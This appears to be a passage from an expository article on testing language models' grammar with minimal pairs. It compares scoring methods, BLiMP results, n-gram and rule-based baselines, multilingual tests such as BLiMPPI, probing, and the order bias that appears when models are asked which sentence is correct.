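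A small team can run a similar check. For *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) built 1,448 Ukrainian pairs, and two of the researchers rated a quarter of the set without seeing the answer key. Both disagreed with the key on four pairs, which all contrasted the same two words for "probably". The researchers decided the words differed only in nuance and removed that contrast from the test.

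### Ways to score a pair

There are several ways to turn probabilities into a verdict, and they can disagree.

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | the total probability of each sentence | later words can reverse the result |
| One prefix | two words after the same beginning | one of the words may simply be more common |
| Two prefixes | the same word after two beginnings | a model can pass and still prefer the wrong word |
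| Two-by-two design | how much a change costs in two settings | each item needs four matched sentences |
| Masked-model score | the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each hidden in turn | the model sees the words on both sides |

Suppose that after "The cats", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" a probability of 0.25. It then gives "numerous" a probability of 0.01 after "are" and 0.001 after "is". The two endings have these probabilities:

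"are numerous": 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002

"is numerous": 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025

The model passes under the whole-sentence method because it gives "The cats are numerous" eight times the probability of "The cats is numerous". It fails under the one-prefix method because it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" straight after "The cats". The methods disagree because the model gives "numerous" a much higher probability after "are" than after "is", which outweighs its error on the verb in the whole-sentence score.

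The two-prefix method compares the probability of "are" after "The cats" with its probability after "The cat". If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 after "The cats" but only 0.01 after "The cat", it passes. It has learned that a plural subject makes "are" more likely, but it still gives "is" a higher probability after "The cats". The one-prefix failure is the most relevant result for someone who wants to know what the model would write next.

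A masked model can't reproduce the one-prefix test, because it also uses the word "numerous" to fill the gap in "The cats … numerous". If it gave these two sentences the same probabilities as the model above, it would favour "are" by eight to one. For whole sentences, researchers compare the two pseudo-log-likelihoods.

Warstadt and colleagues compared the whole-sentence and prefix methods on the parts of BLiMP where the comparison was possible. The averages were broadly similar, but results for some phenomena differed. Transformer-XL did much worse on binding and two kinds of agreement with whole-sentence scoring, apparently because irrelevant words at the end often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2, by contrast, did better on binding with whole-sentence scoring. BLiMP uses the whole-sentence method because prefix methods work only if the critical word is the first sign of the error,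 which would exclude many of its sets. This suits a broad benchmark, but for a study of one construction I would want the prefix scores as well.

Testing some phenomena takes four sentences instead of two. Many speakers reject "What does Kim wonder whether Ann hid?", because "what" has moved out of a clause that begins with "whether". But a model might assign the sentence a low probability because "wonder whether" is rarer than "think that", or because questions that move a word out of an embedded clause are rare. A two-by-two design measures these two effects separately. The surprisals here are invented.

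| | Nothing moves out of the clause | "What" moves out of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| "think that" | "Who thinks that Ann hid the letter?" 30 nats | "What does Kim think that Ann hid?" 33 nats |
| "wonder whether" | "Who wonders whether Ann hid the letter?" 32 nats | "What does Kim wonder whether Ann hid?" 41 nats |

Moving "what" lowers log probability by 3 nats with "think that" and by 9 nats with "wonder whether", so the island accounts for 6 nats. As a simple pair, the two right-hand sentences would differ by 8 nats, 2 of which come from the choice of verb. Warstadt and colleagues recommend a design like this for islands and say that BLiMP's pairs can't support strong conclusions about how models represent such questions.

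Scores that add up log-probabilities also depend on how many tokens each sentence has. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses only BLiMP pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens. The alternative is to divide each total by the number of tokens. The Ukrainian vocative, the form of a name used to address someone, averages about half a token more than the ordinary form. In the Ukrainian results, dividing by length raised average accuracy on the vocative from 15.3 to 32.3 percent but lowered accuracy on all five other phenomena, in one case from 77.3 to 64.9. For one model trained further on Ukrainian, vocative accuracy was 56 percent by one method and 95 by the other, so a single figure is not enough when the methods differ that much.

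### BLiMP results in 2020

The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models in the BLiMP paper and for individual people. The number of sets is in brackets.

| Phenomenon | Example of the contrast | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement (2) | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner-noun agreement (8) | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
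| Subject-verb agreement (6) | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Irregular forms (2) | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Ellipsis (2) | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap (7) | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising (5) | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 67.0 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
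| Binding (7) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| "Ever" and similar words (7) | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure (9) | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers (4) | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (8) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
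| Overall (67) | | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 matched or beat individual people on reflexives, determiners and ellipsis. It was furthest behind on quantifiers and islands, by 14 to 15 points.

The LSTM and Transformer-XL tied overall on BLiMP, but Transformer-XL was 9.6 points ahead on ellipsis and 10.9 behind on irregular forms. Each of those phenomena has only two of the 67 sets, so each gap changes the overall score by about 0.3 points, and the two nearly cancel out. BLiMP's average therefore hides these differences, as perplexity does. Still, the two models mostly scored low on the same sets, with a correlation of 0.9 across the 67, perhaps because both were trained on Wikipedia.

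Even the score for one phenomenon is an average. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 scored 22 points lower and the LSTM 20 points lower when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". Transformer-XL scored only 5 points lower, although its overall agreement score was the lowest of the three.

Scores on the filler-gap sets are even more uneven. After "Brett knew what", the clause needs a gap, such as a missing object, and after "Brett knew that" it must not have one. The models mostly recognised the error when a clause lacked a gap it needed, but not when it had a gap it shouldn't have. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that the models may not have learned the connection between the question word and its gap. Averaging the scores would make it look as if the models partly knew the rule.

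### Where models stand now

Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers that appeared by July 2025. The best model scored at or above human level in 7 of 11 categories, and all but 8 of the 368 category scores were better than guessing. Models were weaker where grammar depends on meaning. Median scores were below 75 percent for islands, quantifiers, words like "ever", binding, argument structure, and control and raising. Models did better on ellipsis, which also depends on meaning, but BLiMP tests only a few special cases of it, and those may be easy.

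These figures describe the published research better than the best models of 2026. The average BLiMP score in the review was 72 percent, lower than GPT-2's in 2020, because many of the papers tested small models. The best model with a full set of category scores was the large version of RoBERTa, released in 2019. Newer and much larger models don't necessarily do better on these pairs. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 84.2 percent.

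Recent tests in other languages show the same unevenness. *BLiMP-RO* covers 50 Romanian phenomena in ten areas of grammar, and pretrained Romanian models had high overall accuracy but persistent trouble with binding and with moving phrases out of clauses. In Ukrainian, the untuned Gemma 3 12B scored 80 percent overall, with 100 percent on subject-verb agreement and 27 percent on the vocative. The 19 models tested averaged 95.1 percent on agreement and 15.3 percent on the vocative, where they usually preferred the form that the test counts as wrong.

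A score like that needs careful interpretation because the Ukrainian answer key follows official spelling rules and usage handbooks. The test includes expressions borrowed from Russian that the handbooks reject. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that, in the cases models most often got wrong, speakers use the rejected form. A model that prefers this form has learned how people write. That preference is a fault in software for official letters, but it's hardly evidence of poor grammar in CoLA's sense, which excludes rules that people have to be taught.

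### The objection that people don't need pairs

Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a better version of it. They wrote in 2024 that if a model needs a comparison, "this already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No such threshold exists, so they consider it unfair to compare a model's score on pairs with people's judgements of single sentences.

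Hu and colleagues reply that even an ideal model would have no such threshold, because a sentence's probability also depends on its message. Minimal pairs reduce this problem by keeping the message nearly the same in both sentences. The researchers add that a test has to suit whatever is being tested.

Hu and colleagues also have evidence that pairs capture something about judgements of single sentences. They paired up English and Chinese sentences that people in earlier studies had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale, and found that larger differences in the ratings tended to go with larger differences in the models' log-probabilities. BLiMP's human scores come from people who chose between two sentences, so people and models did the same task.

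A model may also have information about a single sentence's grammaticality that its probabilities don't show clearly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 pretrained models with a simple probe. They averaged each model's internal representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then classified new sentences by their position along the direction from one average to the other. They fitted the probe on 1,600 labelled sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then applied it to BLiMP's sentences one at a time.

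The probe counted as successful on a set if it beat a version with shuffled labels by at least five points. It succeeded on 13 percent of BLiMP's sets with the smallest model (14 million parameters) and on 94 percent with Qwen3 14B. In a further experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points, so the probe was not simply detecting probable sentences.

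This weakens the claim that models can distinguish grammatical sentences only by comparison. But the probe was generally less accurate than ordinary pair comparisons, and it has the limits of any probe. The objection also still matters somewhat in practice, because a high score on pairs doesn't mean that a grammar checker could flag a faulty sentence from that sentence's probability alone. It would need a corrected version for comparison, or a classifier trained for the purpose.

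### Why asking the model is a different test

Asking a model which of two sentences is correct tests more than grammatical knowledge, because the answer also depends on whether the model can interpret the question and follow the instructions. It may also depend on the order of the options. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed 19 models each pair with the sentences lettered as the first two options in an answer list, then asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of pairs. They named the same letter almost every time, whichever sentence it stood for. A model picking letters at random would have chosen the same sentence both times in about half the pairs.

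Instruction tuning made more difference than size. Every untuned model was consistent on less than 20 percent of pairs, and the four models that exceeded 60 percent were all tuned and had at least 4 billion parameters. For three of those four, asking the model gave similar accuracy to comparing probabilities. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, scored 76.6 percent by probability and 73.1 percent when asked. White and Arase's results showed that asking can also give the higher score in English.

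Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that when inconsistent models are asked which sentence is correct, their accuracy reflects a preference for one position. The paper's scoring method gives a reason to doubt this, because it cancels out such a preference. For each order of the two sentences, the researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the letter of the correct sentence, as a difference in log-probability, and then averaged the two results. If a model favours the first letter by 3 nats and the correct sentence by 0.5, its margins for the correct sentence are 3.5 in one order and −2.5 in the other. It names the first letter both times, but the average is 0.5, which counts as correct. The untuned Gemma 3 12B was consistent on only 19 percent of pairs but scored 84.6 percent by this method, which suggests a weak but real preference for correct sentences.

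### When the probabilities are not available

Many commercial models return only text, so there are no margins to average, and it is essential to ask about each pair in both orders. The model can get a pair right both times, get it wrong both times, or name the same letter twice. A report should give the share of pairs in each group, because accuracy on only the consistent pairs, where the model chose the same sentence both times, can overstate its grammatical knowledge. Gemma 3 12B was right on every consistent pair, but those pairs made up less than a fifth of the test.

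The Ukrainian study used a single wording of the question, included no worked examples in the prompt, and tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters. Consistency rose with size among the tuned models, so the strongest commercial models may do far better. The check requires only one extra question per pair.

Researchers can also have the model continue an opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" many times and count how often it writes "are" and "is". This approximates the one-prefix method, although a chat model still has to understand the request. Detecting a weak preference also takes many samples. If the two verbs have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25, 200 continuations would contain about 40 of one and 50 of the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

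## Checking that a minimal-pair score measures grammar

Researchers can score minimal pairs with the pretrained model alone, so the BLiMP paper's objection to fine-tuning doesn't apply to them. Its other two objections might, because a BLiMP score is also an average and no collection of pairs covers all of English. A model can choose the right sentence without knowing the rule, much as BERT did well on MNLI by matching words.

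### Pairs that word counts can solve

One way to look for shortcuts is to score the same pairs with a model that can capture very little grammar. A 5-gram model, which only counts sequences of up to five words, can learn that plural nouns often follow "these", but it can't connect a verb to a subject ten words back.

Warstadt and colleagues built a 5-gram model from 3.1 billion tokens of newswire. It scored 61.2 percent on BLiMP, and they concluded that a model probably can't solve the benchmark with local word counts alone. That seems right for the benchmark as a whole, but the model's scores on individual sets ranged from 1 to 100 percent.

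| Right / wrong sentence | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| David would cure what snake? / What would David cure snake? | 96 | 77 | 91 |
| Should Monica ever grin? / Monica should ever grin | 1 | 67 | 98 |

GPT-2's 96 percent on the first set is weak evidence that it knows grammar, since counting words scores even higher. Its 67 percent on the last set is stronger evidence, because counting words picks the wrong sentence there almost every time.

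*BLiMPPI*, published in October 2026, applies the same check to words like "ever" in 33 languages. Its 12,866 pairs come from real sentences, such as "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore", which is ungrammatical without "not". *BLiMPPI* trained a 5-gram model for each language, and these models averaged 63.2 percent accuracy. It then split the pairs by whether the 5-gram model got them right. The table gives other models' accuracy on each group. The Goldfish models are small, and each was trained on a single language.

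| Model | Pairs the 5-gram gets right | Pairs the 5-gram gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 megabytes of text | 93.5 | 73.6 |
| Goldfish, 1 gigabyte | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5 | 87.7 |

Across 14 models, this split predicted errors better than any other factor the researchers tested, including the type of language, the amount of web text in it, and the distance between the negation and the word that needs it.

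This does not mean that the models work by counting words. A model that used only the 5-gram model's counts would score 0 on the second group, while the multilingual models averaged 87.7. Some pairs may be harder for every kind of model. Both the 5-gram models and the larger ones did worse as the distance from the negation grew. The paper examines each factor separately, so it doesn't show how well the split would still predict scores among pairs with the same distance.

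Within each model family, the gap between the two groups narrowed as the models grew, partly because large models make few errors of any kind. But Gemma 3 27B made 3.5 times as many errors per pair on the second group as on the first, compared with 2.7 times for the 1B version.

Anyone reporting a language model's minimal-pair score can run an n-gram model on the same pairs and give both the language model's total accuracy and its accuracy on the pairs the n-gram model gets wrong. Each test needs its own baseline because n-gram accuracy can vary widely between tests. In *BLiMPPI*, the 5-gram model scored 34.1 percent in Persian and 89.5 percent in Finnish, where the researchers had built the pairs differently.

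A model can use shortcuts, such as local word counts, to score well on BLiMP, so a high score is limited evidence of grammatical knowledge. This is no reason to go back to perplexity, because local word counts also help predict ordinary text and so improve perplexity throughout.

### Templates and simple rules

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, tried to solve BLiMP without a language model. They wrote simple rules based on which words a sentence contains, how those words end or where they appear. Given "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", one rule picks the sentence without "ever". For the pair that includes "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne", another picks the shorter sentence. The rules averaged 84.35 percent on BLiMP, compared with 81.5 for GPT-2,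 and chose correctly on every pair in 14 of the 67 sets.

Such rules work because BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the pairs in a set share a similar structure. But the comparison is unfair to GPT-2. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the rules, and they could use a different rule for each set. Some rules contradict each other, such as avoiding words like "who" in two sets about question words and choosing them in two others. A language model has to use the same probabilities for every set, with no indication of which rule applies. The 84.35 percent would be a much more serious objection to a classifier fine-tuned on BLiMP, which could learn the rules from the labels.

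Their point about subject-verb agreement is stronger. In four of the six agreement sets, the verb comes right after its subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore do well by making every verb agree with the first noun. Adding sentences like "Behind the houses the dog barks" would expose that shortcut, because their first noun is not the subject.

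Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also compared BabyBERTa, a small masked model, with two simple 5-gram models, one using words and the other parts of speech. They trained all three on English conversation with children. At least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, the test with a child's vocabulary, and on about a third of BLiMP's sets. BabyBERTa still had the higher averages. It scored 78.9 percent on Zorro, against 63.4 for the word-based 5-gram model, and 60.7 percent on BLiMP, against 50.7, which is close to guessing. The researchers' claim that simple models can readily match neural ones therefore holds for many single sets but not for the averages.

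#### An alternative set of sentences

The critique recommends a dataset called LI-Adger as an alternative to templates. It covers 519 sentence types from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight plausible, handwritten sentences with the same structure but different words. Many people rated the sentences one at a time, so the data show how acceptable each sentence is, not just which of two is better.

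The ratings can reveal pairs with no real contrast. In the table, 0 is a person's average rating, and the units are standard deviations.

| Sentence | Published label | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | acceptable | 1.45 |
| John tried himself to win. | unacceptable | −0.87 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | acceptable | 1.23 |
| Sarah accurately counted the change. | unacceptable | 1.21 |

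People clearly prefer the first sentence about John, but they rate the two about Sarah almost equally. A model that preferred "Sarah accurately counted the change" would lose a point for a choice many speakers might also make.

The researchers made 2,391 minimal pairs from this dataset. Every model they tested fell further below human accuracy than models usually do on BLiMP. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, did about as well as BabyBERTa when its scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency. The trigram model was trained on 100 million words and BabyBERTa on only about 5 million, so the comparison is better evidence about the test than about the two designs.

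A second experiment measured how much judgements varied among the eight sentences of each type. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average. Scores from the least variable neural model varied by 0.451, and those from the other neural models by 0.518 to 0.554. Some variation should occur even in a model with perfect grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on its message. The trigram model was the closest to people when log-probabilities were uncorrected, at 0.331, and the furthest from them when they were corrected, at 0.599. This measure is therefore a poor guide to which model has better grammar.

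#### Checking the sentences

Hu and colleagues (2025) define minimal pairs strictly, which helps to find bad ones. The ungrammatical sentence must be an attempt to express the grammatical sentence's most likely message, with a single error. The pair "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" fails because the second sentence contains more than one error. BLiMP's pair "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture" seems to fail too, since changing the noun changes the message.

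Natural sentences need checking as well. Reviewers checked samples of pairs from 17 of *BLiMPPI*'s languages, and in 9.6 percent of their judgements they found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. In English the figure was 30 percent. For example, "She talks to anyone" is acceptable without a negation, so the researchers removed "anyone" from the English test. The samples deliberately included the pairs on which models had done worst, so the problem was probably less common in the full test.

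Faulty sentences in BLiMP weaken one piece of evidence against perplexity, the BLiMP paper's learning curves, on which reflexives improved quickly and islands barely at all. However, the 2020 comparison of 20 models found gaps between perplexity and grammar scores using different, mostly handwritten test suites, on which n-gram models never scored appreciably above chance. The calculations showing that rare constructions barely affect perplexity don't depend on any test sentences.

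### Whether the decisive word makes the difference

A model can also choose the right sentence because of the wrong word. One example is the invented model that favoured "is" straight after "The cats" but still preferred "The cats are numerous" as a whole. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences is the sum of the differences at each word:

at the verb: log(0.20 / 0.25) = −0.22

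at "numerous": log(0.01 / 0.001) = 2.30

The total favours the grammatical sentence by 2.08 nats, but the verb's contribution favours the ungrammatical one. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate how much of the preference comes from the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, from March 2026, tests a more elaborate version of this idea. The researchers put both sentences of a pair into one prompt, which labels "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the two sentences, so both labels are wrong. A model should assign the first prompt a higher probability. The researchers compared each token's perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability, between the two prompts. If the model assigns the first prompt a higher probability for the right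 reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from "herself" and "himself".

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two BLiMP sets and three other tasks. On the BLiMP sets, the decisive words mattered more than other words but explained at most about 50 percent of the difference. Across the tasks, high accuracy did not coincide with a high share explained by the decisive words. The paper concludes that models also rely on cues beyond the expected ones.

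The 50 percent figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from a measure that takes the *average* share of the decisive words and subtracts the share of a typical token. Suppose "herself" and "himself" each cause half the difference and no other word contributes. Their average share is then 50 percent, so even a model that behaved perfectly could score no higher. A simpler measure in the paper adds the shares together, which removes this limit. The decisive words did not account for the whole difference on that measure either, which better supports the paper's conclusion.

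Another problem is that differences in perplexity give great weight to improbable tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00009, its perplexity rises by 1,111. If another token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its perplexity rises by only 98, even though its surprisal rises by 3.91 nats, compared with 0.11 for the first token. The researchers chose perplexity because they wanted extreme values to stand out, but small changes in improbable tokens can then outweigh changes in the words that matter. This may be why their sanity check reached only about 0.6 out of 1, when the one real word among nonsense words should have explained everything. They also suspect that the nonsense words' unstable probabilities contributed.

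The prompts also make this a different test from BLiMP. When a left-to-right model scores "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" separately, every word before the pronoun has the same probability in both. Only the probabilities of the pronoun and the full stop can differ, so irrelevant words are unlikely to determine which sentence scores higher.

Research on models' internal workings gives some reason to trust their scores on agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examined seven models and identified the units that responded most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. These units contributed causally to the models' performance. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, relied on overlapping units, and the same pattern appeared in Russian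 and Chinese. We would not expect that overlap if the models used a separate trick for each test set. The shared units may still implement something simpler than the rule in a grammar book.

If irrelevant words affect the result for many pairs, researchers can compare probabilities at the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, instead of over the whole sentence. Perplexity can't be corrected this way because it is an average over every word.

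### Why one rule needs several tests

In BLiMP's sets on question words, a preference for one word can look like knowledge of a rule. The models tested in 2020 usually gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability when the error was a missing gap after "who" or "what", but not when it was an ungrammatical gap after "that". The table gives their accuracy in percent on BLiMP's two sets for each error.

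| Error in the wrong sentence | Right / wrong word | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing gap | Danielle finds out that / who many organizations have alarmed Chad | 83 | 97 | 86 | 97 | 97 |
| Missing gap, longer distance | Christina forgot that / who all plays that win worry Dana | 81 | 97 | 91 | 94 | 92 |
| Illicit gap | Nina has learned who / that most men sound like | 18 | 43 | 42 | 56 | 77 |
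| Illicit gap, longer distance | Martin did find out what / that every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | 20 | 14 | 17 | 56 | 75 |

"That" is the right answer in the first two sets and the wrong answer in the other two. A model that always preferred "that" would therefore score 100 percent on the first two and 0 on the others. The LSTM's 97 and 14 percent on the longer sentences are close to this pattern, so its high scores on the first two sets don't show that it learned the rule.

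Averaging each set with its counterpart cancels out such a preference. Across the two longer sets, the 5-gram model averages 50.5 percent and the LSTM 55.5, so there is little evidence that either learned the rule. GPT-2 averages 75, which suggests it learned part of the rule. People also found illicit gaps harder to spot, so some of GPT-2's weakness may be due to the sentences themselves.

Warstadt and colleagues present these sets as a warning, and advise drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept only after considering several sets.

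The 2020 suites by Hu and colleagues build this requirement into each item. One item has four versions:

- "I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests"
- "I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests"
- "I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests"
- "I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests"

To pass an item, a model must assign higher surprisal to "the food" after "what" than after "that". When "the food" is missing, it must assign higher surprisal to "in front of the guests" after "that" than after "what". Both comparisons measure surprisal only on later words, so the probability of "that" or "what" itself doesn't affect the result. Random guessing passes 25 percent of items.

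The same precaution works for any rule. If one word is always the right answer in a set, researchers can add a matching set in which it is always wrong. This problem supports the BLiMP paper's criticism that perplexity, as an average, can hide a model's grammatical weaknesses, but it also affects BLiMP's own averages. The LSTM averaged 73.9 percent across the seven sets on question words and gaps, which hides its score of 14 percent on one of them.

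### What the tests leave out

The suites by Hu and colleagues cover 16 of the 47 phenomena (34 percent) in a syntax textbook, from 11 of the 15 chapters they surveyed. That count is generous, since it includes parts of speech, for example, because one group of suites requires a model to tell nouns from verbs.

Warstadt and colleagues looked for BLiMP's phenomena in several syntax textbooks and found nearly all of them in at least one. This shows that BLiMP tests standard topics, but not that it tests most of them. Its format rules some out, including most kinds of ellipsis. BLiMP also can't mark which person a pronoun refers to, so it tests only one of the three classic principles about pronouns and the nouns they refer to.

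The case against GLUE is weakest on coverage. CoLA's sentences don't have to fit a template, so CoLA may well contain a wider range of constructions than BLiMP. The coverage criticism still applies to GLUE's average score, and CoLA still has the problem of requiring fine-tuning.

#### English and other languages

BLiMP tests only one variety of English. Some speakers accept "Suzy don't lie", but BLiMP would count it as an error, so a model that had learned another dialect well could lose points.

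A high score in English is weak evidence of a model's grammatical knowledge in other languages. In *BLiMPPI*, all 12 multilingual models scored above 98 percent in English. Cohere's Aya 32B scored 98.6 in English and 53.2 in Icelandic. The Icelandic test has only 47 pairs, and *BLiMPPI* checked them by machine translation instead of asking speakers, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the 12 models' average in Icelandic was also low, at 77.7.

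The research also covers a narrow range of models. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 58 percent of the results come from BERT and its variants, including 30 percent from BERT itself. About two thirds of the work tests only models of a single language. General claims about language models' grammatical knowledge therefore rest heavily on one family of masked models.

#### Comparisons with children

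The BabyLM competition uses BLiMP to help study how children learn grammar, which requires further assumptions. Bazin and colleagues examined these in September 2026.

The first concerns the training text, which is supposed to resemble what a child hears. Transcribed speech made up only 58 percent of the competition's second dataset. The winning entry of 2024 was trained on a custom mixture, with about 19 percent transcribed speech and 10 percent conversation with children. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic mixture would be.

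The second concerns repetition. The organisers of the early rounds allowed unlimited passes over the training text, reasoning that people can remember what they have heard and keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. The later limit of ten passes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

They also question whether BLiMP tests the right constructions, because it mostly tests common ones, while the debate over innate grammar is about constructions that children rarely hear. LSTMs and Transformers trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children scored barely above chance on two rare kinds of question. One is the parasitic gap, as in "Which book did you return without reading?", where a single question word fills two gaps.

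Finally, the competition compares models with the 88.6 percent accuracy of individual crowdworkers. Bazin and colleagues suggest that their majority vote, which is about 96 percent accurate, might be a more accurate standard. By that standard, GPT-BERT's 86.1 percent is about 10 points below human accuracy.

They conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the argument for innate grammar. These objections limit what researchers can learn about children from a BLiMP score, but they don't make perplexity or GLUE more informative about grammar. A perplexity figure for the same models would involve the same assumptions about training text and repetition.
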